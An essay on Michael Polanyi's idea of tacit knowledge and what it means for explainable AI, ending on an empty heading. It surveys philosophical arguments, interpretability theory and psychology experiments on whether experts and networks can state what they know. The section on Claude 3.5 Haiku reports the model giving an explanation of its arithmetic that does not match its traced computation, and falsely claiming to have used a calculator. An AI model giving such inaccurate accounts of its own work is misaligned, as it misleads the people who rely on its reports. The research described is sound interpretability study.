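# Michael Polanyi's tacit knowledge and the limits of explainable AI

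## What Polanyi meant by knowing more than we can tell

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that guides what someone does but that they cannot fully state. Most adults can ride a bicycle or recognise a friend across a street, but few can explain how. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1891–1976) gave the idea its best-known wording, "we can know more than we can tell". Writers on artificial intelligence have since taken it up, partly because some AI systems acquire skills that nobody has written down as rules, and partly because the human experts these systems assist or replace often cannot explain their own judgments. Polanyi's sentence can mean more than one thing, and whether anyone should demand explanations from a machine depends in part on which meaning is used.

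Polanyi came from Budapest, took doctorates in medicine and physical science, and fled Germany for Manchester when Hitler came to power. In 1948 he gave up his chair in physical chemistry there for one in social sciences (Smith, 2003, *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*). He set out his theory of knowledge in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and more briefly in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), which contains the famous sentence about knowing more than we can tell, later nicknamed "Polanyi's paradox". Two of his papers, *Tacit Knowing* (1962) and *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), cover much of the same ground. He preferred the term "tacit knowing" because he meant an activity. Gourlay (2005) argues in *Tacit knowledge* that Polanyi's theory has little or no room for a separate kind of knowledge that is tacit.

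### The face and the from-to structure

Polanyi's standard example is recognizing a face. A person can pick out an acquaintance among a million people but usually cannot say how. Any description they give will probably fit millions of others. The features are in plain view, so hidden information can't fully explain the difficulty.

Polanyi explains this by how attention works. Someone who recognises a face relies on the eyes, the line of the mouth and the spacing between them as clues, but does not attend to them. Polanyi calls this subsidiary awareness. The person attends to the face, which is focal awareness. The mind joins the clues into a whole, and this changes how they look. A mouth seen as part of a familiar face looks different from the same mouth on its own. Polanyi calls this a "from-to structure" because the person attends *from* the clues *to* the face. The person knows the clues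 only through what they contribute to the face, and so has no list of them to consult when asked.

A small experiment of Polanyi's shows how we rely on clues we don't attend to. If you move your finger back and forth while looking at it through a pinhole in a sheet of paper, it seems to swell as it comes closer. The paper hides the surroundings, which in ordinary sight help keep the finger's apparent size steady even though you aren't attending to them.

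Subsidiary clues can be conscious or unconscious. Polanyi mentions a skier who is intensely aware of controlling every part of the body but could not name the principles that keep him upright. We are never conscious of other clues, such as the strain in our eye muscles.

The police likeness, or Identikit, fits Polanyi's claim even though it gets a face out of a witness, because the witness uses knowledge of the face at every step and never describes it. In the version Polanyi described in 1962, British police kept a file of 550 slides showing different eyes, lips and chins. The witness chose the nearest match for each feature, and the police assembled a composite from the choices. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) observe in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* that this works only because the witness can compare each drawn feature with a remembered whole. The composite is also rough, and Polanyi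 adds that even a real photograph may not be enough. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over pictures of a suspected accomplice named Gold, and recognised Gold only when he saw a film of him walking.

Polanyi found laboratory support in work by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock when a "shock syllable" appeared, but could not identify those syllables when questioned. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the finding in 1956 and accepted it in 1960. Polanyi treated the finding only as confirmation, and said he would not have relied on it so heavily without the richer evidence from the psychology of perception.

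### The bicycle formula

A bicycle that leans to the left will fall to the left unless it also turns left. Seen from the bicycle, the turn produces an outward push, and at the right radius this push exactly offsets the tendency of gravity to tip the rider over. If *v* is the speed, *θ* the angle of lean from the vertical, *g* the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²) and *r* the radius of the turn, then balance requires

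$$r = \frac{v^2}{g\tan\theta}$$

A cyclist riding at a leisurely 4 m/s and leaning 5 degrees needs to turn with a radius of 16 / (9.8 × 0.087), or about 19 m, where 0.087 is the approximate tangent of 5 degrees. At 2 m/s, the radius is about 5 m. Halving the speed makes the necessary turn four times as tight, which is why slow riders wobble the handlebars so much. Polanyi gives a shorter form of the rule, in which the radius is proportional to the squared speed divided by the lean angle. The two forms are approximately equivalent for small angles.

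The rule for balancing a bicycle can be stated, but Polanyi argues that nobody learns to ride by memorizing it, because such knowledge is "ineffectual, unless known tacitly". Tsoukas (2002), in *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?*, gives two reasons. A rule guides action only once the rider has absorbed it and stopped thinking about it, and the rider must cope with many particulars that the formula omits. A beginner also has no instrument to measure the angle of lean, and would fall before finishing the calculation.

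Gourlay says riders do not follow this rule, even unknowingly, and that Polanyi was "completely wrong" about how cyclists balance. The evidence comes from Doyle, who in 1988 examined the tracks that wet tyres leave on dry ground. Riders believe they start a turn by steering the way they want to go, but the tracks show that the front wheel first turns briefly the other way.

Cases like this one, in which a person would rather not know, fit Polanyi's account better than Gourlay allows, because Polanyi had written that a cyclist may have an entirely wrong idea of how cycling works and still cycle happily.

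The formula also concerns a lean that the rider has to correct, whereas the tyre marks record how a rider starts a turn on purpose, so calling it "completely wrong" goes too far. Gourlay's broader complaint is stronger. The formula describes the path of any balanced bicycle, whoever or whatever is steering, so it is not evidence that the rider's nervous system contains such a rule. The bicycle may also do some of the balancing itself. In *The stability of the bicycle*, Jones tried to build an unridable bicycle by cancelling the forces that help keep an ordinary one upright.

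### Learning to read an X-ray

Polanyi had trained as a doctor, and he drew on his own radiology classes, a story Héder retells in *Knowing your robot*. The professor tried hard to explain what students should look for in lung X-rays but could offer only vague-sounding terms. Those who specialised still learned, by looking at X-rays while someone who could read them pointed out and named the features. They proved their skill by finding the relevant features in images they hadn't seen before, whose contents their teachers had already confirmed.

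Polanyi concluded that people pass on this kind of skill by example. *Tacit Knowledge*, a background paper from the London School of Economics, quotes at length from *Personal Knowledge*, where Polanyi describes an apprentice who watches the master and picks up the rules of the art, including rules that the master does not know. An art that nobody practises for a generation therefore disappears. Polanyi calls the written rules of an art maxims. They help people who can already fit them into their practice, but they cannot replace the practice. A textbook of diagnosis lists the symptoms of each disease, but the student has to learn at the bedside what those symptoms look like in a patient.

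Polanyi thought instructions had some use. Someone who has memorized a driving manual can sit at the wheel, find the parts from the illustrations and try out the operations. As the driver becomes skilled, Polanyi writes, the text moves to the back of the driver's mind.

An obvious objection is that people teach skills, so they must be able to tell what they know. Polanyi answers that instructions always leave a gap, which the pupil closes by an intelligent effort, discovering something the teacher could not put into words. This is plausible for reading X-rays and riding bicycles, but it also makes his claim hard to refute, because he can attribute any success in teaching to the pupil's own effort.

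### The pianist's fingers

Polanyi thought that because a person knows the clues by relying on them, focusing on them directly causes trouble. A pianist who concentrates on their fingers can come to a halt. A batsman who watches the bat misses the ball. If someone says the word "table" twenty times while attending to their lips and tongue, it turns into noise. In each case, on Polanyi's account, the meaning of the parts is their bearing on the music, the stroke or the thing named, and they lose it when a person attends only to the parts.

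The damage need not last, since the pianist recovers by turning back to the music, as Tsoukas points out. Polanyi also held that taking a whole apart can deepen a person's understanding of it if they then put the parts back together. He compared this with motion studies, which pick out the separate movements in a skill and can be useful in training. He therefore did not oppose analysis, but he thought it was incomplete until someone could see or do the whole thing again.

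### Why nothing can be completely explicit

Polanyi extended the claim from skills and perception to all knowledge. He argued that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge, and that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable".

Polanyi argues that a person always has to judge how a statement applies to the world. Tsoukas illustrates this with a map. A walker using one has to find their own position on it, trace a route, and then recognise the landmarks in the actual landscape. A guide to map-reading would help, but the walker would have to understand and apply the guide too. At some point they have to recognise, without further instructions, that this building is the station on the map. Definitions have the same limit. Explaining a word for a thing in the world ends in pointing at examples, and the learner has to grasp what the examples have in common.

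The argument is a good one, but it shows only that people who use a statement always rely on something unstated, not that some particular thing must always remain unstated. The walker could spell out how to recognise a station while relying on some further ability, and could then spell out part of that ability too.

### Three senses of "cannot tell"

Polanyi's examples cover three different situations.

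First, the knower cannot say how they do it, as with the cyclist and the people who received the shocks. Other people may be able to explain it. Lazarus and McCleary, for example, knew which syllables came before a shock. Polanyi accepts this, writing that motion studies may reveal how cyclists keep their balance, but that the cyclists could ride before anyone had made the study.

In the second case, nobody can put the knowledge into words. The radiology class comes closest to this, because the professor could describe what he knew no better than the students could. It is unclear whether Polanyi thought such knowledge would always remain unstated. LSE's paper finds both views in *Personal Knowledge*. Polanyi says there that science still relies on the connoisseur's eye only where measurement has not replaced it, which suggests a temporary gap. He also says that the rules of technical skills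 can rarely be specified completely, and then only after extensive research, so some may never be. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected in 1968 that an answer to "how does one do it?" must exist, even if a creature that knows how to do something doesn't know the answer. Fodor may be right, but the answer could still be too long or too intricate for anyone to understand.

Third, someone can state the knowledge, but hearing it does not give the hearer the skill. The bicycle formula is the plainest example, but Polanyi gives others. People who put on spectacles that swap left and right know exactly what correction to make, yet they still blunder about for days. Mapping everything that happens in a man's eyes and brain as he looks at something would not let a physiologist see what the man sees. This sense comes closest to Polanyi's own account of what he meant. After describing the pupil who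 closes the gap that instructions leave, he wrote in 1962 that this was the sense in which we can know things we cannot tell.

Each claim needs different evidence. If a cyclist correctly explains how they balance, then that cyclist can tell what they know. If a physicist gives the correct explanation, then somebody can tell it, even if cyclists say they can't. Only a test of listeners could show whether hearing either explanation enables someone to ride.

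### Some terms from artificial intelligence

Polanyi doubted that a computer could reproduce thought, because he thought that trying to do so meant assuming that thinking consists of steps someone can explicitly identify. Programmers of his day did generally write out such steps. A *neural network* is instead a program made of many simple units joined by adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure changes the weights little by little, over many examples, until the outputs are close to the desired ones. A network that learns to detect tumours in X-rays ends up with a very large set of numbers, without anyone having written it a description of a tumour.

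*Opacity* means that people cannot follow a system's workings well enough to say why it gave an output. A network can be opaque even to engineers who can print out every weight. *Explainable AI*, or XAI, covers methods meant to show people how or why an AI system reached an output, for instance by highlighting the parts of an X-ray that most affected the result. *Interpretability* is the study of a network's internal parts to find out what they compute, such as whether a group of units responds to the edges of ribs.

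## How the claim has been applied to neural networks

Polanyi was describing how people know things, but economists and computer scientists later used his sentence to explain what machines can and cannot do. Autor (2014) wrote in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* that engineers cannot program a computer to carry out a process that neither they nor other scientists explicitly understand, and he called this limit on automation "Polanyi's paradox". His examples include cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl, naming a bird from a glimpse and writing a persuasive paragraph. He used the paradox to help explain why computers had replaced many clerks and bookkeepers but few cleaners or managers. In the United States, sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs fell from 60% of employment in 1979 to 46% in 2012.

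Autor's paradox is narrower than Polanyi's claim because it limits programmers only when nobody can explain the skill. A programmer doesn't need cyclists to explain how they balance if a physicist can. The balancing formula is useless to a beginner, but a computer with a lean-angle sensor can use it by redoing the calculation many times a second.

Autor saw two ways to automate a task whose rules nobody knows. Engineers can simplify the surroundings, as in warehouses where robots only carry shelves across a level floor and people still pick out the goods. Or they can use machine learning, which he called an "end-run" around the paradox, and train a network on examples instead of writing rules.

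Autor described such machines as inferring the rules that people tacitly apply. Training does not guarantee this, because a network can match the examples in other ways. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, recounts how Lapuschkin and colleagues found in 2019 that a successful image classifier recognised horses by a watermark that happened to appear on every horse picture in the training set. A trained network may therefore have a skill that nobody has stated, and that skill may differ from the one people use.

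### How much of the opacity is a choice

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati thinks developers have caused some of this opacity themselves. In a 2021 column in Communications of the ACM, he accepted that hand-written knowledge had failed for tasks such as recognising faces, where people have no theory of what they do. But he objected to training systems from examples even for tasks where people do have a theory, which he called "Polanyi's revenge". He had heard, for instance, that companies turn their written procedures into training data so that a system can relearn them. He compared this to a new employee who refuses to read the procedures and insists on working them out by watching.

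One of Kambhampati's cases is a commercial melanoma detector that misclassified harmless moles when surgeons had marked the skin next to them. Any dermatologist could have said that the ink doesn't matter. But a developer can't simply add that sentence to a network's weights, and Kambhampati concedes that nobody has a fully principled way to combine stated knowledge with learning. Often the stated knowledge is only a starting point, which training then alters.

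He is probably right about the waste, but it is less clear how much opacity his remedy would remove. People now routinely put written procedures in language models' prompts. Like Polanyi's maxims, a written procedure does not fully explain how to apply it, and how the model does so still depends on weights that nobody can read as rules.

### Whether a robot can know tacitly

Héder calls autonomous robots themselves tacit knowers "at least on the level of animals". Polanyi had attributed tacit knowledge to all animals, even amoebas, because each has an "active center" that coordinates its actions. Héder argues that a robot has an equivalent, a point where information and control come together. He adds that robots show what Polanyi called emergence, meaning that they work by principles that the laws of physics and chemistry do not determine. Finally, robots can put little or nothing of what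 they do into words.

The last two reasons are weak. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, points out that Polanyi considered even a sieve to be more than its physics, and a sieve cannot describe its work either. Language models do produce long explanations of their own work, whether or not they are correct. Héder's case therefore rests mainly on the control centre and on how much robots can do.

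Polanyi's from-to structure also needs someone who attends from the clues to the whole. Lowney sees a strong resemblance between this structure and a neural network, which combines many inputs that mean little separately into one output. But he says that machines model the process without experiencing it. Explaining why robots are opaque does not require settling whether machines experience the process.

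A robot's skill is opaque partly because it depends on more than the robot's program. If a company sells the same self-driving car in bright yellow and pale grey, and pedestrians notice the yellow one sooner, the yellow car will have fewer accidents, although the software is identical and the designers never thought of colour as part of driving. A hot processor slows down, so the car may also recognise the same scene less well on a hot day. Designers can't list every such factor in advance. But anyone who compares the accident records can discover the effect of the paint and write it down, so this kind of unstated knowledge can be made explicit.

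### Whether building a machine makes a skill explicit

The sociologist Harry Collins draws nearly the opposite conclusion from a machine that performs a human skill. Lowney reports that Collins's *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what a master could tell an apprentice but doesn't. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, belongs to the body. Collective tacit knowledge, such as knowing when a misspelling is deliberate, belongs to a society.

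Collins thinks that people can in principle make relational and somatic tacit knowledge explicit, and that one way is to build a machine. If a robot rides a bicycle, a chain of material causes produces the riding, and engineers can take the robot apart and say what each part contributes. He extends this argument to neural networks, partly because they run on ordinary digital computers, whose operations people can trace step by step.

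Lowney replies that a network is as hard to put into rules as the skill it reproduces. The network has "hidden layers" of units between its input and its output, and programmers cannot directly read off the functions of these units. People can write rules to describe what the network does, but they keep finding exceptions and have to patch the rules.

Collins asks whether there is a mechanism that someone could trace, while Lowney asks whether people can state what the mechanism does in terms they understand. A trained network passes Collins's test because a file of its weights is a complete description of how it turns inputs into outputs. A company can also copy the file to a thousand machines and give each one the whole skill at once, without an apprenticeship, which Polanyi thought impossible for an art. But nobody learns how to spot a tumour by reading the file, so Lowney's test is more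 useful for explainable AI.

Lowney goes too far when he says that a complex network is irreducible in principle. He relies on Polanyi's argument that you could not tell from a complete physical description of a steam engine whether it was working or broken, because "working" is a matter of engineering and purpose. That may be true, but engineers can explain steam engines in engineering terms. Even if physics alone cannot explain a network, somebody might explain it at another level.

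Collins's boundary has problems too. He thought driving in traffic needed collective knowledge and that computers would never do it. Self-driving cars now drive in traffic, so either driving never needed that kind of knowledge or machines can acquire some of it.

### Tacit knowledge as a rule inside the system

Some philosophers of AI use "tacit knowledge" in a sense that comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky and owes little to Polanyi. Chomsky suggested that speakers build sentences by grammatical rules they cannot state. The philosopher W. V. Quine objected in 1970 that many sets of rules fit the same speech, and asked how anyone could tell which of them guides the speaker. The same problem arises with a network that sorts cats from dogs, because its outputs may fit the rules "pointy ears mean cat" and "slitted pupils mean cat" equally well.

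Martin Davies answered in 1990 that the difference lies in the causes inside the system. Budding sets out his three conditions for saying that a network tacitly knows a rule:

- *Semantic description.* The inputs and outputs must stand for something, as a sentence about the Eiffel Tower and the answer "Paris" do.
- *Causal systematicity.* Where several inputs share a pattern of meaning, one common mechanism must produce their outputs. All questions about where the Eiffel Tower is should pass through the same component. A network that had memorised each question separately would fail, even if it gave the same answers.
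- *Syntactic structure.* Those inputs must share some physical property, such as a pattern of activity, that brings the common mechanism into play.

Davies himself thought that neural networks of this kind failed the condition of syntactic structure. A network's activity for the word "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two phrases share no fixed pattern. Budding relaxes the condition for language models. These represent words as long lists of numbers, and she thinks it is enough that inputs with similar meanings get similar lists. This is reasonable, but she doesn't say how similar the lists must be. Her case therefore depends heavily on evidence that the model processes such inputs in the same way.

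Budding draws on an experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022), who tried to change a single fact in a language model. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and corrupted its internal activity until it stopped answering "Paris". They then restored the activity piece by piece and found that the parts most important for bringing the answer back lay in certain middle layers. Next they altered the weights in one of these layers so that the model would place the tower in, say, Berlin. The edited model gave the new location even when they reworded the question, and its walking directions to the tower went past the Brandenburg Gate. Most unrelated facts stayed the same. Budding concludes that the edit probably changed a common mechanism, though she calls the evidence preliminary.

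Later work weakened that conclusion. Budding reports that Hase and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits where the tracing method had located the fact. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored at that spot. It also may not show that the original answers had a common cause, because a strong enough change could override many separately memorised sentences and produce the same results. Budding accepts that the tracing may be unreliable and suggests that a fact may be spread over several layers. The experiment shows that researchers can change a model's answers about one fact fairly selectively, but not that they have found the rule.

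In *Explanations in AI as Claims of Tacit Knowledge*, Lam (2022) uses the same idea to judge explanation methods. Some, such as LIME, fit a simple model to a network's outputs for inputs close to a given case, so the support for their explanations is only statistical. Lam prefers methods that find a rule in the network's internal parts, because they can show that the network tacitly knows the rule.

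A researcher who locates the rule can write it down, so this knowledge is tacit only in the sense that the network cannot report it. For Polanyi, tacit knowledge was usually what an explanation leaves out. Budding allows for internal structures that nobody could describe in meaningful terms even in principle, but whether networks contain any is an open question.

Chuma and colleagues offer another model, a computer memory. In one setting it gives an exact record of how it reached a result, and in another it ranks the possible routes without giving reasons for the ranking. Two of the four authors work for Shuhari System, which sells a version of the memory.

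### Whether the valuable abilities are the unexplainable ones

A much stronger claim appeared in March 2026. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues by contradiction that no one can fully explain a large language model (LLM). The proof compares such models with expert systems, programs that engineers built, mostly in the 1980s, by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. It runs as follows:

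1. Suppose that someone can fully explain a language model.
2. A full explanation is a set of human-readable rules that describes what the model does on every input.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. History has shown that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So the rules cannot cover everything the model can do.
6. This contradicts the supposition.

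Cheng concludes that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly the ones that rules cannot capture, since expert systems already had the rest.

The argument fails at step 4. The historical record covers only the expert systems that people managed to build with the time and methods they had, while step 3 is about every readable set of rules that could exist, including ones nobody has thought of.

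Whether step 4 is true also depends on what "human-readable" means. A language model's calculation consists of additions, multiplications and other simple operations, each of which a person can read. If that is enough, the calculation itself is a readable set of rules that matches the model, and step 4 is false. If "human-readable" means that a person could take in the whole set, Cheng needs to show that no set that small could match the model. This is quite likely true, but the failure of 1980s software doesn't prove it.

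Even a sound proof that no set of rules covers everything a model does would not support Cheng's conclusion that rules cover nothing valuable. A model that can add up an invoice has a valuable ability, for example, and school textbooks teach the rules of addition. Cheng also grants that expert systems succeeded in some narrow fields.

Cheng also explains why skill is hard to state, using an old Chinese story in which Cook Ding carves an ox with perfect ease. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he used a moment earlier. Cheng says these conditions are impossible in principle to write down because they vary continuously and depend on each other, while language and logic work in separate steps. In Cheng's view, the number of conditions is not the problem.

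But people often write down relationships between continuous quantities. The bicycle formula relates speed, lean and radius in one short line. Cheng cites as evidence scientists who describe skilled movement with differential equations, which also relate continuous quantities. Language models run on digital hardware that stores each number to a limited precision, so they too work in discrete steps. Cook Ding's skill may well involve too much to write down, but that is the explanation Cheng set out to replace.

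Cheng also fails to rule out help from other machines. Cheng argues that if a larger system explained a smaller one, someone would then have to explain the larger system. But no one would have to if people can test the explanation itself, for instance by checking whether it predicts what the smaller model does next.

### What a simpler explanation must get wrong

A mathematical result gives a more careful version of the same worry. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats a model as a function *f* that turns inputs into outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function *g* that imitates it. He measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written *K*, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes the function. His "complexity gap theorem" states that

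$$K(g) < K(f) - c \;\Rightarrow\; g(x) \neq f(x) \text{ for at least one input } x$$

where *c* is a constant that depends only on the type of computer. An explanation that is much simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere.

If *g* agreed with *f* on every input, they would be the same function, and the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*. So *f* could not be more complex than *g*, which contradicts the assumption that it was.

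A model that gives a yes-or-no diagnosis based on 20 yes-or-no symptoms must handle 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations of symptoms. If its answers follow no pattern, describing them all takes about a million bits. A page of 3,000 characters holds about 24,000 bits, so no one-page explanation of such a model can be right about every patient.

The theorem still allows a short explanation to be perfect when the model's answers follow a pattern. If the model outputs yes exactly when a patient has both fever and a cough, one line explains it, however many weights the network contains, because *K* measures the complexity of the function, not of the network. An explanation can also be as complex as the model, though it may then be too long for anyone to use. And the theorem guarantees only that a simpler explanation is wrong at least once. A one-page rule that was wrong about one patient in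 a million would satisfy it, and that patient's combination of symptoms might never occur. The theorem therefore gives little support to Cheng, who cites it and claims to go further, because it doesn't show that the mistakes involve the model's valuable abilities.

Explanations can also be much simpler if they cover only cases close to one another. Suppose a small change in the input can change the output by at most *L* times as much. The model's output for any patient within a distance *r* of a given patient then differs from its output for that patient by at most *L* × *r*. With *L* = 2 and *r* = 0.01, the single number the model gave for that patient is within 0.02 of its output for every patient in this neighbourhood. Rao claims that short explanations suffice for larger neighbourhoods too, but his proof leaves out the information needed to record the model's output in each part of the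 neighbourhood.

That single number is accurate, but it hardly explains anything. A doctor can use it to predict the model's output for similar patients, but not to understand why the model gives that output. The weakness comes from Rao's definition of an explanation as a simplified copy of the model. People often want to know what caused an output instead. "It recognised the horse by the watermark" is a useful explanation, and because it isn't meant to predict the model's output for every picture, the theorem doesn't apply to it.

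## Experiments on whether experts and networks can state what they know

To test someone's explanation of their own judgment, researchers need independent evidence of what produced the judgment. Psychologists get it by changing one thing in a situation and seeing whether people's choices change too. Researchers who study neural networks can also trace and alter a network's internal activity. Researchers have used both methods to identify plausible explanations that were wrong.

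### The shoppers and the stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by in a shop chose the best-quality pair from four identical pairs of nylon stockings and then explained their choice. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had affected them, usually with a worried look.

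The researchers found this by accident, after failing to influence people's choices with smells. They suggested that shoppers may habitually wait to choose until they have seen everything, which would favour whatever they see last.

The result shows that position affected choices across the group, but nobody can tell which individuals it affected, because some of the people who chose the right-most pair would probably have chosen it wherever it lay. Nisbett and Wilson also accept that people may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly.

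Embarrassment is a less likely explanation for another of their results. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and later asked them, among other things, to name a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the rate of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students still remembered nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason, saying instead that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it. When the researchers asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that these had probably had an effect. But the students seem to have been guessing, because for one answer more than twice as many reported an influence as the pairs had probably influenced, and for others nobody reported one.

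Nisbett and Wilson think people explain their own behaviour mainly from general beliefs about causes. Their best evidence comes from 152 students who read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, some of them without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract. Yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact, and those who hadn't read it predicted almost the same effect. Because the two groups' answers were so similar, the students who had read the passage probably weren't basing theirs on the experience of reading it. On this view, people often explain their own behaviour correctly, but only because the real cause is often the obvious one.

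Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations in which they expected mistakes, so these experiments do not show how often people are wrong in everyday life. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tested whether shoppers knew what had caused their decision, whereas introspection is about the deciding itself. That may answer the criticism of introspection, but it doesn't help anyone who asks an expert for an explanation to learn what caused a decision.

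### When people's reports are accurate

Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can reliably report what they attended to if it is still in short-term memory. The best method is to have them think aloud as they work. Someone asked a general "why" question afterwards may find it easier to make up a theory than to search their memory.

On this account, if the shoppers never attended to the position of the stockings, they had no information about its effect to remember. They also saw the stockings in only one arrangement, so they could not compare their choice with the one they would have made in another.

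Ericsson and Simon cite strong evidence that reports can be accurate under better conditions. In a 1963 experiment by Dulany and O'Connell, people stated the rule they were using to sort illustrated cards and then placed each card. Their placements matched their stated rules on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

Sorting cards by a rule one has just stated is very different from reading an X-ray, however, and practice makes reports worse. Dean and Martin found in 1966 that people learning pairs of syllables often reported using an item from an earlier list to link the two. A group that went through the pairs ten more times after learning them reported fewer such links. Ericsson and Simon think this is because the step had become automatic. Their theory therefore predicts that experts, after years of practice, will often have less to report than beginners. This supports Polanyi's claim that skilled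 people cannot explain how they do what they do, but it gives no reason to think that nobody else can explain it.

An accurate report can also leave something out. In another experiment that Ericsson and Simon describe, people learning a concept wrote down their rule for it and sorted a set of test items. A week later, they sorted the items again using only their written rules, and strangers sorted them using the same rules. The writers' new sorting was closer to the strangers' than to their own original sorting, so they had probably known something they had not written down. But all the sortings were similar, and the rules averaged only about eight words, so the writers might have said more if pressed.

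### How Claude added 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's small language models, for 36 + 59, and compared the model's explanation of how it got the answer with a trace of its internal activity. To make the trace, they looked for *features* (patterns of activity that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6) and worked out which features influenced which others.

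The model worked along two routes at the same time:

- *The rough size.* Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92.
- *The last digit.* Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The model had in effect memorised this fact, as children memorise that 6 + 9 is 15.

Together the routes give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The next closest, 85, is 7 away. The rough estimate was off by 3, but it only had to be close enough to pick out the right group of ten.

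When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply gave the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, and add 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. The reply is partly right about the last digit, since the model did combine the 6 with the 9. But the trace shows no carrying, and the 9 in the tens place came from the rough estimate.

The researchers also tested whether the last-digit feature affected the model's answers when it was predicting the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Counting from 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1959 + 36 = 1995. They replaced the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" with one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9". Since 9 + 9 is 18, the year should then end in 8, and the model's prediction changed to 1998.

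The Anthropic researchers say the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. Nothing made the explanations match the method. The mistake resembles those of Nisbett and Wilson's students, who also gave the kind of explanation that people usually give. The model could not correctly describe how it did the sum, but outsiders largely could, so the example is not evidence that no one can state such knowledge.

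This evidence comes from only one sum by one small model, and the trace is incomplete. The researchers also asked the model for a brief explanation afterwards, which is close to the worst way to ask a person, according to Ericsson and Simon. Language models often write out their steps before answering, which is more like thinking aloud, and these steps can be accurate. When the same model wrote out steps for the square root of 0.64, the trace showed that it used the square root of 64, as it had written. But when it had to find the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the trace suggested that it had guessed.

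Developers could try to train models to explain their calculations better by rewarding explanations that match a trace. This would require correct traces, so someone else would have to explain some of the model's calculations before the model could learn to do so. Developers would then need to find out whether the model could also correctly explain calculations that nobody had traced.

### Explaining how to sex a chick

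Hatcheries that supply egg farms want to remove male chicks within hours of hatching, before paying to feed them. Professional sexers open the chick's vent, examine a pinhead-sized bump for about half a second, and sort up to 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. Horsey (2002) notes in *The art of chicken sexing* that sexers say they often have no idea how they decide.

Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years. They gave him 18 photographs and asked him to circle the part that mattered in each. They compared the circled parts and saw that the male ones bulged outwards and the female ones were flat or hollow. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch of the difference.

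The experts could already put more of their skill into words than their reputation suggests. Carlson knew where to look, and some sexers described males as "round" and females as "pointy". But none of those interviewed could remember seeing a simple diagram during training. Like the apprentices Polanyi described, they had learned by practising under an expert, who checked the results as they sorted live birds.

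Biederman and Shiffrar then had 36 students and staff at two universities, who knew nothing about chick sexing, sort the 18 photographs. About half of them then spent roughly a minute reading instructions on where to look and what shapes to look for. Everyone sorted the photographs again in a new order, without being told which of their first answers were right. The novices had averaged 60.5% at first, and those who read the instructions now scored 84%. The 16 who did not read them went from 59% to 54%. Five professionals averaged 72% on the same photographs.

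The novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. The researchers compared how often each group got each photograph right. The correlation between the two sets of scores, which would be 1 if they rose and fell together perfectly, was 0.21 before instruction and 0.82 after it. The increase in correlation is better evidence than the novices' higher score that they were now using much the same visual clue as the experts.

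A minute's reading did not make the novices better chick sexers than the professionals, who had an average of 24 years' experience. The photographs mostly showed rare and difficult types, and the professionals were used to live chicks, whose bumps they could squeeze to see the shape better. The novices had not learned to handle a chick. The result is also less certain because the researchers found the rule by studying the same 18 photographs they used in the test, so they did not show how well it works on new ones. In addition, everyone who read the sheet came from one university, and everyone who didn't came from the other.

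The sheet also left out much of what takes sexers so long to learn. The sexers estimated that it took them about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy, but years to learn all the rare types. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that an album of labelled pictures would speed this up, but did not test one.

Even so, the experiment is good evidence that people can put this skill into words, at least its main visual clue. It also shows that an explanation can give someone part of the skill, which the bicycle formula fails to do. This is probably because the novices could already tell a bulge from a hollow and needed only to know where to look, whereas a beginner on a bicycle cannot yet act on the formula. Polanyi could correctly reply that recognising a bulge is itself a tacit ability, but most people have that ability, so it doesn't explain why chick sexing seemed so mysterious.

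### Reading a network neuron by neuron

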